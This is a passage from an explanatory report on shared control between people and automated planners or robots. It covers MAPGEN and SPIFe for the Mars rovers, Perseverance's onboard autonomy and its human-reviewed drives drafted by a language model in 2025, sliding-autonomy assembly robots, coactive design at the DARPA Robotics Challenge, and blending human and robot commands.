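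If the operator tries to drag the arm test past 12:00, it stops there. The builders called this a constrained move. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues contrast it with an ordinary editor, which lets the user put an activity anywhere and flags problems afterwards. The builders also provided a "super-move", which temporarily drops the order that the planner chose for activities that can't overlap. With a super-move, the operator could put the arm test at 13:00, after the drive. The drive could then go back to 11:00 without breaking the rule about the arm.

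Operators could also ask the planner to add activities. Requests that weren't yet in the plan waited in a list called the hopper, and there were three ways to use it:

- "Plan all" built the whole plan automatically.
- "Plan selected goals" added the requests the operator had picked to the plan already on the screen.
- "Place selected goals" added one activity as close as possible to a time the operator chose.

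The planner had to answer quickly, so it didn't try every possibility. It limited the computing effort for each activity based on the activity's priority, and left out any activity it couldn't fit within that limit. An activity left in the hopper might therefore still have fit, which made it more important for someone to look at what was missing.

MAPGEN didn't request help from the operator, so it avoided Friday's problem of waiting for an answer. It enforced the rules continuously, and the operator decided when it should plan.

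### Why operators rarely pressed "plan all"

"Plan all" produced plans with close to the largest possible number of observations, which was the planner's measure of a good plan, but operators rarely used it. Bresina and colleagues give two reasons.

One was the approval meeting, where the operator had to explain the plan, defend it and sign off on it. In early tests, people found that a completely automatic plan had an unintuitive structure and was too hard to analyze in the time they had. If a scientist asked why a measurement was at 14:00 and not at noon, the operator needed a better reason than that the planner had put it there.

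The planner also lacked much of what people knew about good plans. Scientists cared about which observations to give up first and which times were best. Engineers wanted a sensible pattern of power use and a plan simple enough to turn into commands. The builders didn't think they could write all this down formally, so a plan with the most observations could still be worse than another.

Operators preferred "plan selected goals". They added a few requests, looked at the result, adjusted it, then added more. This gave roughly the same plan as "plan all", but the operators understood how it fitted together. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any time, which is useful when a meeting is approaching.

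Operators objected to being responsible for a plan they couldn't explain. The spacecraft team had doubted Remote Agent's planner because it was new software, but MAPGEN's operators happily let it move activities and enforce rules all day. A more accurate planner wouldn't have removed their objection. One that explained its choices well might have, at least for plans where the missing preferences didn't matter.

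This preference for building in small steps probably helped with safety too. Operators who add five activities at a time have to look at the plan repeatedly, and they may be tempted to skim if they receive two hundred at once. However, Bresina and colleagues didn't measure whether operators caught more mistakes this way.

### What its builders would have changed

The clearest lesson for Bresina and colleagues was that the planner needed to give better explanations, especially when it couldn't do what the operator wanted. In the invented plan, the arm test stops at 12:00 because the panorama has to finish by 15:00, the drive comes before the panorama, and the planner has put the arm test before the drive. The operator can easily change only the last of these constraints, which is also the hardest to discover because no person chose it.

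MAPGEN could display a "minimal nogood", a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied at once but would be consistent if any one of them were removed. Operators found this useful when editing constraints. But while they were building a plan, the set could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used it, to find bugs.

Working in small steps made these explanations longer. Each new activity brought constraints that often conflicted with orderings the planner had chosen before that activity was added. A chain of these choices could extend across most of the day. Bresina and colleagues tried to shorten the explanations by hiding the internal details of activities and combining runs of familiar constraints. This typically made them ten times shorter, but an explanation with 300 constraints would still leave people 30 to read before a meeting.

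The other main problem was that users couldn't express preferences. A scientist could require three atmospheric images to be between thirty minutes and six hours apart, but couldn't ask for them to be as far apart as possible. They could limit a spectrometer reading to between 10:00 and 15:00, but couldn't say that noon was best. Operators could tighten a constraint, see whether the plan still worked and try again, but this took too long.

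If the software includes preferences, someone has to decide how to combine them. Suppose, using invented scores, that one plan scores 9 out of 10 with the camera team and 3 with the spectrometer team, while another scores 5 with each. Adding the scores favors the first plan, 12 to 10, but judging each plan by its least satisfied team favors the second. Bresina and colleagues had methods for both calculations, but the scientists had been settling such questions by negotiation. The calculations also take time, and the planner still had to respond quickly, so *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences* (Bresina, Khatib and McGann, 2006) tested methods that don't search every possibility.

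Operators made other requests that MAPGEN couldn't meet. They wanted to freeze part of a plan so the program couldn't change it, and to ask questions such as what they would have to give up for a longer drive. They also wanted to break a rule temporarily while rearranging a plan. MAPGEN couldn't allow this because its propagation worked only on plans with no violations. The builders designed a way to switch rules off and on again, but never had the chance to add it.

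There are also good reasons to break a flight rule in the final plan. *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) explains that managers sometimes formally waive a rule because it doesn't apply in the circumstances, or because the spacecraft is already in trouble and breaking the rule may be safer. A planner that treats every rule as absolute is least helpful in such an emergency.

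### How much difference did it make?

MAPGEN is usually said to have increased the mission's science by 20% to 40%. SpaceNews attributed the figure to estimates by mission staff, relayed by Kanna Rajan and his team, who built the software. The staff knew the job well, but they had to estimate what they would have achieved without a tool they used every day, and Rajan's team had an interest in the figure. It is better treated as an informed guess that MAPGEN helped than as a measurement of how much.

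The longer record gives more reliable evidence that people kept using MAPGEN. The rovers far outlasted their planned 90 sols, and MAPGEN was still part of daily planning in 2009. By then the team had moved to ordinary weekday shifts and often had to plan two or three sols at once. Activity planning often took less than 45 minutes for up to three sols, compared with up to four hours for one sol at the start.

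Barrett and colleagues credit most of that improvement to a spreadsheet rather than a better planner. Before each shift, someone used it to sketch a "skeleton plan" of when the rover would be awake, what kind of work it would do and how much energy it would have left. This often took less than 15 minutes per sol. The skeleton plan gave the scientists a good idea of how many observations they could request, so their requests needed less cutting later. The team could build the spreadsheet only after months of experience had shown which patterns were most common.

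The skeleton plan also changed how the operator used MAPGEN. On most days, the operator inspected a nearly finished plan, deleted or shortened a few observations to save power, and moved others into the gaps. Constraints made these small changes easy but large ones harder. The software allowed an observation to be moved from one sol to the next, but this broke so many constraints that people under time pressure rarely asked for it.

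### Successors: the planner as an adviser

McCurdy, Pyrzak and Vera (2006), in *The design of efficient ground software tools*, argued that MAPGEN's technology was solid but that its designers had paid too little attention to how people would use it. Specialists in human-computer interaction from Ames had watched the rover team work for ninety days, and they helped design MAPGEN's successor, SPIFe. The Phoenix lander's team used SPIFe, and NASA also adopted it for the Mars Science Laboratory, the Curiosity rover's mission.

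SPIFe kept the constrained move and still used EUROPA, in a new version, but it no longer kept the plan valid at all times. Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues (2006), in *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble*, write that users can find it very disconcerting when activities jump around for no apparent reason, even if the program is correcting a violation. SPIFe's planner lists the violations and tries to explain them, but changes nothing until the user selects "Fix Violations". It may then move activities or remove some from the plan. It marks each activity it moved, and the user can undo the whole repair.

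Users can also leave a violation in place. Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy (2011) report in *Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)* that users often do this, most commonly because the planner's model is wrong, rather than the plan. The user waives the violation and records a reason, which stays with the plan for later checks. There isn't time during a planning shift to correct the model, so without waivers people would have to work around a rule they knew was wrong.

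This gives the user more control, but the plan may now be invalid. Someone has to review the list of violations and decide which matter, and a tired operator could waive a real problem. A written reason for each waiver at least lets colleagues question the decision.

The planner's new role also made it easier for missions to accept. The Phoenix team had left automated planning out at first because money and time were short and it seemed risky. In Remote Agent, the planner had called on other flight software for information. The new system's designers reversed this, making EUROPA a separate service that a mission's own tools could call. A mission could then remove it without rebuilding everything else, which helped persuade the Phoenix team to include it. They used it mostly to check and repair the timing of activities, which didn't require a model of the spacecraft.

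MAPGEN scheduled each drive within the day, but none of these tools planned the drives in detail. Other specialists wrote the drive commands separately. They studied a three-dimensional picture of the terrain and broke the route into short steps with safety checks between them, because a wheel could slip or dig into sand that looked firm. A language model later drafted some of the routes for Perseverance.

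## Perseverance: rover routes drafted by a language model

Spirit and Opportunity could steer around obstacles by themselves, but JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that their self-driving software evaluated the terrain for only about 5% of the distance they covered. For Perseverance, which landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021, the figure is above 90%.

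People on Earth and two programs share control of Perseverance. The people choose the scientific targets and draw a route of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. The navigation software, AutoNav, steers from one waypoint to the next, and the Onboard Planner adjusts the timing of the day's activities. For two drives in December 2025, the team used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to draft the waypoints.

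### Steering between waypoints

AutoNav photographs the ground while the rover is moving, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and picks a path. It can scan up to 50 feet (15 meters) ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. That is far enough to steer around a boulder, but not to see that a promising valley ends in deep sand, so the rover still needs an overall route from Earth.

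The 90% figure overstates how much of the steering the rover does. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the 42.3 kilometers that Perseverance had driven by 11 December 2025. The rover was free to steer around obstacles for 75% of that distance and followed the path sent from Earth for another 23%. The 90% figure probably includes stretches where the software mapped the terrain but had no control over the route.

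People also set the limits within which AutoNav chooses. They can mark keep-out zones it must avoid and keep-in zones it may not leave, and they set the steepest tilt it may accept. The tilt limit was 16 degrees at landing, which was cautious and worked well on the crater floor. But for two months in the spring of 2024, the ground was so steep or rocky that the rover couldn't use AutoNav at all. The team later raised the limit, after simulations showed that this wouldn't harm overall performance.

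Sometimes the team overrides the rover's safety stops. Late in 2024, Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that it couldn't measure its own movement by comparing pictures, and two drives stopped early. For the next drive, the team switched off the usual response to such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 meters. The ground was firm, and engineers knew from the mechanical design that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 meters without moving forward. Perseverance's team could temporarily break a rule for good reason, as MAPGEN's operators had wanted to do.

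### Rescheduling the day

Until October 2023, planners fixed the time of every activity in advance. They couldn't predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they used conservative estimates, as Parjan and Gaines explain in *In OBP We Trust* (2024). If planners set aside 11:00 to 13:00 for a drive and the rover arrived at 12:15 (the times are invented), it would wait 45 minutes for its next task, using more power than it generated just by staying awake.

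The Onboard Planner took over this timing on 5 October 2023. It makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or ends early or late, and at regular intervals. In the example, it could start the next task early and could also spend the saved energy on an optional activity, which people have requested only if there are resources to spare. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96% of the optional activities ran successfully. These added about 7.7% to the activities the team had scheduled directly.

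By December 2025 the planner had run more than 400 plans covering over 700 sols. It revised the schedule an average of 16 times a day, according to Chien's 2026 talk *Trusted AI on Mars*. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that idle time fell significantly. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (2026) reports that scientific productivity rose by more than 10%. Much of this evidence comes from people who built the planner, but it covers two years of daily use, compared with two runs in one week for Remote Agent.

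The Onboard Planner is also simpler than Remote Agent's planner because it never undoes the placement of an activity while building a schedule. It may therefore leave out an activity that a longer search would have fit in, but its developers could prove that it always finishes.

The Perseverance team introduced the planner gradually, as Remote Agent's designers had hoped to do with their system. Testing began two years before the planner took control and included three short trials on Mars. More than 150 staff completed a training course. By September 2025, no fault had forced the team to go back to fixed times.

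### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

Human drivers chose the waypoints, usually placing them no more than 100 meters apart, as JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains. For the December trial, JPL's engineers gathered data and lessons from years of driving the rover and gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude's information about the terrain came from high-resolution orbital images and digital elevation models, which map the ground's height and show how steep it is.

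Claude first identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It then built the route from ten-meter segments, criticized its own draft and revised the waypoints, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

The engineers ran these commands through the simulation the mission uses every day, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves and made what Anthropic describes as minor changes. Where the route went through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side, the drivers divided it more precisely than Claude had. They had ground-level pictures, which Claude hadn't received, that showed the ripples more clearly.

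The team then sent the plans to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 meters on 8 December and 246 meters on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours. AutoNav could still choose its own path within the keep-in zones, so the rover's track didn't have to match Claude's line exactly.

The drives were less independent of human planners than the first announcement suggests. JPL says the route was created "without the input of human route planners" and that the AI used the same imagery and data as they do. But Claude did not have the ground-level pictures on which the drivers based their correction. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* also shows that the drivers planned the opening stretch on 10 December themselves, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead. This arrangement is about level 5 on the ten-level scale, because the commands went to Mars only after people had approved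 them. The drivers had more control than that level requires, since they could edit the draft, not just accept or refuse it.

### What two drives can show

The team measured how far the rover drove and where it went. Engineers estimate that Claude will halve route-planning time and expect it to make drives more consistent, but Anthropic gives no timings from the two drives to support the estimate.

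How much time drivers save depends heavily on how long they spend checking Claude's route. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that drivers need two hours to draw a route and one hour to check it. If Claude draws the route and drivers need an hour and a half to check it because it is unfamiliar, their work falls from three hours to an hour and a half. If checking takes two hours, they save only one hour. Preparing the material for Claude also takes time, though much of that work should carry over from one drive to the next.

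Two successes are also weak evidence of safety. If one draft in ten would have got the rover into trouble, there would still have been an 81% chance of both drives going well. The drives also tested the whole arrangement, including the drivers' corrections and AutoNav, which could have steered around a rock that Claude had missed. A better test of Claude would be to have it and human drivers plan the same fifty routes separately, then ask other drivers to judge the routes without knowing who planned them. That would be fairly cheap and wouldn't require sending a bad route to Mars.

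The method doesn't seem to have replaced human route planning since then, though it may have been tried again. When Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world in October 2026, JPL still described AutoNav as plotting a course between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth".

On 2 February 2026, the rover took over another job, working out its own position after a 159-meter drive by matching its pictures to an orbital map. Maimone and colleagues expect this ability to allow drives of a kilometer or more in a single plan. On a drive that long, the rover will usually have no ground-level pictures of the far end before it sets off. Human drivers would then have to rely on orbital data for much of the route, as Claude did, without the ground-level pictures that let them correct Claude's draft at the sand ripples.

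### Checking a route without rules to inspect

MAPGEN operators could look up the constraints behind a plan, but there were often too many to read. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes Crosscheck, a more helpful tool for operators of Perseverance's scheduling software. It displays the schedule and shows exactly why an activity was left out.

Claude's route doesn't come from a list of rules like this. An engineer can ask Claude why the route passes to the left of a ridge, but the answer is more output from the same model and may not describe how Claude chose the route. The engineers therefore have to check the route itself.

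This is a smaller change than it sounds, because nobody can inspect the rules in a human driver's head either, and the mission already had a simulator for checking commands. A route is also fairly easy to check, because it is a series of points on a map that an expert can go through one at a time.

The simulator is useful because it works independently of Claude. It uses a model of the rover to calculate where each command would take the rover, however convincing Claude's reasons sound. Claude's criticism of its own draft is a weaker check, because if Claude mistook sand for rock when drafting the route, it may do so again for the same reason when reviewing it.

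The rover's new positioning software has a similar weakness. It runs on a processor with faulty memory, so it repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimeters. This protects against random memory errors, but a mistake in the program itself would probably affect both runs the same way, so they would still agree.

A simulator can miss things too, particularly hazards that are absent from its terrain data. JPL says the check of 500,000 variables was meant to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that it predicted hazards along the route, which it could do only as well as the data allowed. On the climb out of Jezero Crater, the experienced team expected one slope of 15 to 20 degrees to be easy because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The ground was loose, and the wheels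 slipped so much that many drives stopped early. A simulation that assumed firm ground would also have failed to predict the slipping.

The only correction that Anthropic describes in detail came from drivers who had better pictures than Claude. This suggests that a reviewer's separate information can matter as much as their judgment. Reviewers also need to know what to look for, but Anthropic counts less time spent on training among the benefits. Drivers who have planned few routes themselves will probably be worse at spotting a bad one, and reviewers tire of approving drafts that are nearly always fine. The team has few experts to spare. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left during the period they cover, shrinking the team by 53%, and that budget cuts let it replace only 40% of them.

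Giving the learned model a smaller job can make checking easier. In *OWLS*, Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, only to score how easily a rover could cross the ground at each point in a camera image. The software converts the scores into speeds, and an ordinary planner finds the fastest path. The team tried this on a physical rover, on simulated Mars and Moon rovers over 200 computer-generated terrains, and on real planetary images.

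If such a path crosses a patch of sand, an engineer can check the scores to see whether the model scored the sand as firm ground or the planner chose a slow crossing over a long detour. The engineer still has to recognize that a score is wrong, and a single camera image covers much less ground than the orbital pictures Claude used. But engineers could have the model score orbital pictures too, and leave the choice of waypoints to a planner whose rules people can read.

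## Robots that share control: an assembly team and the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The people who plan Perseverance's drives finish their part before the rover moves. When a robot is near enough for live video, its operator can take over in the middle of a task, fix a failure as it happens, and give control back a minute later. For this to work, someone has to notice the failure, the operator has to understand the situation quickly, and the robot has to continue from whatever state the operator leaves behind.

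At Carnegie Mellon University, Sellner, Heger and colleagues worked on these problems with three robots that built a structure together (*Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, 2006). They had in mind solar power arrays a kilometer wide, which many teams of robots would assemble in orbit while a few people on Earth supervised them. In the laboratory, the robots built a square from four beams and four connectors. The connectors stood on casters and rolled away when pushed, which roughly imitated working in space.

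A robot called the Crane held a connector still from above. The Mobile Manipulator, an arm on a wheeled base, pushed the end of a beam into the connector. The Roving Eye carried the cameras, and the other two robots relied on it to locate everything.

### Splitting a task into doing and checking

The software divided nearly every task into an action part and a monitoring part, and the operator could take over either one. For example, the Mobile Manipulator was good at docking beams, but the final gap was about the size of the camera's measurement error, so the software sometimes couldn't detect whether a beam was in place. A person watching the video often could, so the robot could do the docking while the person decided when it was finished.

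If the Roving Eye lost sight of an object, reversing the roles worked better. The person moved the camera, and the software reported when it had found something. A person could guess where to look, whereas the Roving Eye on its own swept the camera over a fixed grid. But the software recognized objects by their barcodes, and the person couldn't easily tell when it had read one. Neither this arrangement nor the earlier one fits a single level of the ten-level scale.

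The other robots kept working while the operator controlled one of them. If the operator braced a connector with the Crane, the Roving Eye detected when the connector was secure, and the Mobile Manipulator then brought the beam. This worked only if the operator kept roughly to the plan, and Simmons, Singh and colleagues had not yet solved the problem of operators who departed from it. They explain in *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly* (2007) that an operator might give up, do extra work, or finish the job in a way that violates a condition the software depends on.

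### Predicting who would be faster

The robots asked for help when they estimated from their records that the operator would finish a task sooner. For both the robots and the operator, the software tracked the chance of success and the average time taken by a success and by a failure. It kept separate figures for attempts that followed earlier failures, because a robot that had failed once was more likely to fail again.

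Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the robot has an 80% chance of docking a beam on its first try. A success takes 60 seconds and a failure takes 100. The operator always succeeds but needs 150 seconds. If the robot tries first and the operator takes over after a failure, the expected time is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (100 + 150) = 98 seconds. This is less than the operator's 150 seconds, so the robot should try first.

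If the robot fails, its chance of success on the next try might be only 30%. The expected time if it tries again is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × (100 + 150) = 193 seconds. The operator needs only 150 seconds, so the robot should ask for help.

The software kept these records for each operator, so it asked a skilled operator for help more often than a slow one. For a novice, it fitted a learning curve to predict how the next attempt would go. After 15 to 20 attempts at a task, it treated the person as an expert and used their past averages.

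Getting control back was harder for the software, because operators rarely gave it up voluntarily. If an operator's attempt ran well past their usual time, the software therefore counted it as a failure and requested control back. Friday, the office agent in Electric Elves, took decisions back from people who hadn't answered, whereas these operators had answered and were working on the problem.

Sellner and colleagues describe some problems with this method. When an operator tried to hand a task back, the software usually repeated its calculation, reached the same answer, and immediately reassigned the task to the operator. It also didn't track how busy the operator was, so several robots could request help at the same time and then stand waiting.

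### Four ways to build a square

The experiment compared four modes:

- Remote control: the operator controlled all the robots throughout.
- Full autonomy: the robots worked without a person.
- Help on request: the robots could call the operator, who couldn't otherwise step in.
- Mixed initiative: the robots could call the operator, who could also take over at any time.

The researchers had hoped to recruit operators from outside the project, but novices were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training, so two project members served instead. Each did 48 runs, building one side of the square per run, and the robots did 24 runs alone.

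Remote control took an average of 729 to 911 seconds per side, depending on the operator, and the other three modes took 437 to 492 seconds. The robots succeeded in 75% of runs on their own and in 96% under remote control. Success generally rose with the operator's involvement, so mixed initiative did better than help on request. With help on request, a robot can't ask for help with a failure it hasn't detected, and one operator did no better in this mode than the robots did alone.

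The difference in reliability matters more for a whole structure than for one side. If failures on different sides are independent, robots that complete each side 75% of the time will complete all four without a failure only 32% of the time. At 96% per side, they will do so 85% of the time.

Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, conclude that sliding autonomy is nearly as fast as full autonomy and nearly as reliable as remote control. Their evidence is stronger for speed than for reliability. The average times leave out failed runs, which favors the less reliable modes, but the correction is fairly small. If every failed run took as long as a successful one and the robots then started again, full autonomy would take about 583 seconds per completed side, still much less than remote control. The difference in reliability, between 75% and 96%,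 comes to about five runs out of 24.

The experiment also varied both whether operators could interrupt and whether they were watching. With help on request, operators did another task with their screens off until an audio signal called them, while with mixed initiative they watched constantly. Mixed initiative's higher success rate could therefore come from the operators' attention as much as from their right to interrupt, though in practice an operator who isn't watching has little use for that right.

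The two operators rated remote control as about twice as much work as the shared modes. They disagreed about helping only when the robots asked, which one found easy and the other frustrating. The researchers suggest that the frustrated operator was so good at the job that the robots kept calling her back just as she had returned to her other task. Simmons and colleagues later reported that operators who only answered requests had a much lower workload than those who watched all the time, but two operators who disagreed are too little evidence for that conclusion.

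An operator who returns from another task also has to work out what went wrong. In a separate experiment, 32 people played a video game between calls for help, then watched a recording of a robot's failed attempt and chose its cause from seven possibilities. They answered fastest after seeing 5 to 10 seconds of video and most accurately after seeing 20 seconds. Extra camera views also improved accuracy but slowed their answers. The measured times didn't include fixing the problem, so they understate the delay a hasty wrong answer causes.

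### Coactive design: who can help with what

The Carnegie Mellon software mostly decided which party should do each part of a task. Coactive design, a method from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), also considers how each party can help while the other does the work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues used it to prepare for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency contest for disaster-response robots (*Coactive Design*, 2014).

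The first round of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, in 2013, took place in simulation. A remote operator controlled a humanoid robot called Atlas, with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk over mud, hills and debris, attach a hose to a spigot and turn a valve, and drive a car. Teams had nine months to prepare.

The designers begin by listing the subtasks and what each one requires, such as recognizing an object or moving a hand accurately. They then rate whether each party can do the subtask reliably, unreliably, only in part, or not at all, and how well the other party can help. Johnson and colleagues call the interdependence hard if that help is essential, and soft if it only makes the work faster or more reliable. For example, two people carrying a table too heavy for either of them have hard interdependence, and if one warns the other about a step, that is soft interdependence.

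For picking up the hose, the main results were roughly these:

| Part of the job | Robot | Operator | What the team built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the hose | Can't do it | Can do it easily from the video | A virtual hose that the operator drags onto the real one |
| Carry out footsteps | Can do it | Can't help much because of the delay | A reliable walking program |
| Position the hand | Can do it, but not always | Can do it, but not always | Virtual arms that the operator can drag into place |
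| Check the grasp | Can't do it | Can do it from a good viewpoint | A three-dimensional view from any angle |

Because of the table, the team didn't write a program to recognize hoses, which would never have been as reliable as the operator. The table also showed them that walking had to work with little human help, so they put a lot of effort into it.

The designers then work out what each kind of help requires. The operator has to be able to see the robot's relevant state (observability), know what it will do next (predictability), and change what it does (directability). The same requirements apply in reverse, because a robot can also warn or guide a person.

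The virtual hose met two of these requirements. If the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one on the screen, so the operator could see the error and correct the estimate by dragging the virtual hose back. The virtual arms made the robot predictable by showing a pose before the robot moved, and they turned red if the robot couldn't reach it.

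Operators used the virtual arms for 99% of arm commands in the five hose runs. For the other 1%, they controlled the joints individually. This is slow and difficult, but the team would have failed three of the runs without it. A designer who looked only at how often operators used individual joint control would probably have removed it.

The team also tried automating the grasp by recording a successful one and replaying it. This often failed, because the robot couldn't check its own grasp and the operator no longer had a chance to check it. The team then let the operator step through the recording and preview each action, but an operator who spotted a mistake still had to abandon the attempt and make a new recording. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip any step.

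In the contest, the team used about ten of these recordings in each hose run, and half of them ran without intervention. Eight of the 50 failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

Team IHMC won the round with 52 of 60 possible points, and the second-place team scored 39. Each team's robot fell 12 times, so fewer falls don't explain the win. Johnson and colleagues credit the team's ability to recover and try another way. This explanation fits the hose runs, but a contest can't separate the effect of a design method from the effects of a team's other strengths, including its walking program. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same tools without the method.

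### Falls and operator errors with real robots

The challenge moved on to physical robots at the Trials in December 2013 and the Finals in June 2015. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) report in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* that the team came first or second in all three phases. At the Finals, it came second to a South Korean team. Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report.

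DARPA deliberately made remote control difficult. The operators worked from a garage on the other side of the fairgrounds. According to Robohub, once a robot went through the door into the test building, its connection dropped to 9,600 bits per second, with occasional one-second bursts of faster data. Operators couldn't steer every movement over this link.

No robot in the DARPA Robotics Challenge ran a whole task from a general instruction such as "turn that valve". Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, found that the leading teams that used the Atlas robot divided the work in much the same way. Operators usually pointed out objects, while the software planned the walking and kept the robot balanced. The operators could also correct the footsteps.

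Many robots fell, and videos of them became popular. Atkeson and colleagues, who competed on the WPI-CMU team, explained the falls using teams' own reports and the recordings. They found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast, but trying to finish quickly did cause trouble for the operators. All of the top six teams, including IHMC, had major operator errors that led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a reset, in which people had to rescue the robot.

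Software also caused failures. IHMC's robot fell on the stairs on the first day, partly because of a bug that the team had missed despite careful programming and a lot of testing, so it would be unfair to blame the operator for the fall.

WPI-CMU avoided falls, partly by not hurrying. Its first run finished about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit. Its software also estimated whether the robot was pushing itself off balance, and froze the robot if so. When the robot nearly pushed itself over during the drilling task, the software stopped it, which gave the operator enough time to move it back to safety. This is a simple way to transfer control because the robot doesn't have to work out a solution. It only works if stopping is safe, which is often true of a robot standing with both feet on the ground but not of a car on a highway.

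Atkeson and colleagues initially thought the robots were the main problem in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, but by the end they thought the operators were. They also credit the operators with the robots' good performance, so removing them would have made things worse. They recommend making mistakes less likely and easier to undo, and suggest that the best interface may be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button.

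That is in tension with another of their findings, that operators wanted to control the robot at several levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch between them quickly. IHMC's hose runs support the operators' preference. A sensible compromise would be to hide the detailed controls until something goes wrong, provided that operators practice using them. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) compared the teams' methods with their performance and suggests that balancing the operator's abilities with the robot's helped. The evidence is a correlation across a small number of teams, which also differed in their robots and budgets.

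### Does a more autonomous robot need more coordination?

Coactive design is based on the claim that machines need to coordinate better with people as they become more autonomous. It draws on a 2004 article by Gary Klein and colleagues, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. The challenges include making machines that are predictable and directable, show their status and intentions, negotiate goals, and help manage people's attention.

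In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue that joint work depends on each participant being able to predict what the others will do. An operator who controls every movement of a robot arm remotely knows what it will do next. If the arm plans its own movements, the operator needs another way to find out what it is about to do and to change it.

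Help can also create a new need for coordination. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog finds a way around obstacles, but the person now has to tell it where to go. Similarly, once IHMC's robot could carry out a whole recorded grasp sequence, the operator needed previews, pauses and a way to edit the steps.

This argument is persuasive for a robot that sometimes fails in ways a person can fix, but weaker for one that rarely fails. Early elevators needed an operator, but people now ride them with almost no coordination beyond pressing a button. In a similar case from IHMC's own table, the operator couldn't help the robot keep its balance, so the team improved the walking program instead of adding more communication. Better coordination is therefore most valuable when a machine can do most of a job but still needs a person's help.

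The main objection is how much practice operators need. Atkeson and colleagues say that only operators who had practiced for months could control the robots, and even they made errors. A real emergency may not allow time for that much practice. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) describes how, after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, operators with minimal training had to learn on the job to get robots through doors and over rubble, under great stress and in protective clothing.

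Coordination also limits how many robots one person can supervise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. One operator could serve at most ten robots, if their requests never overlapped. If each request took three minutes because the operator first had to study the robot's situation and plans, the limit would fall to four. A team that wants one person to supervise fifty robots would do better to reduce the number of requests than to improve how each one is handled.

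The tenth of Klein and colleagues' challenges is controlling the costs of joint activity. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address it directly, but say their table at least directs effort to where help is most useful. In the virtual round, they knowingly accepted a penalty for sending more data to the robot. The penalty was small, as they scored 95 for saving bandwidth and the best score was 99. But in that round an operator worked with one robot for half an hour at a time, which is the easiest case for close cooperation.

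### Blending two commands

So far, the person and the robot have mostly taken turns or done different parts of a task. When they share control of one arm, a common method is to blend their commands many times a second:

*u* = (1 − α) *h* + α *r*

Here *h* is the person's command, *r* is the robot's, and *u* is the command the arm carries out. The number α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that several existing systems fit this description.

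Suppose someone uses a joystick to guide a robot arm toward a mug on the left. The person steers the arm left at 2 centimeters per second. The robot predicts that the mug is the goal and calculates a speed of 6 centimeters per second. If α is 0.5, the arm moves left at 4 centimeters per second, so it reaches the mug sooner and with less effort from the person.

But suppose the person wants a glass on the right and steers right at 4 centimeters per second, while the robot still predicts that the goal is the mug. The blend is 0.5 × 4 to the right and 0.5 × 6 to the left, so the arm moves left at 1 centimeter per second, against the person's command. With α at 0.25, it would move right at 1.5 centimeters per second. Designers therefore often raise α only as the robot becomes more confident about the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's user study suggests that the best amount of help also depends on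 the user.

Averaging the person's and the robot's commands can fail even when both are good. If the person steers left around a post and the robot steers right, the averaged command may send the robot straight into the post.

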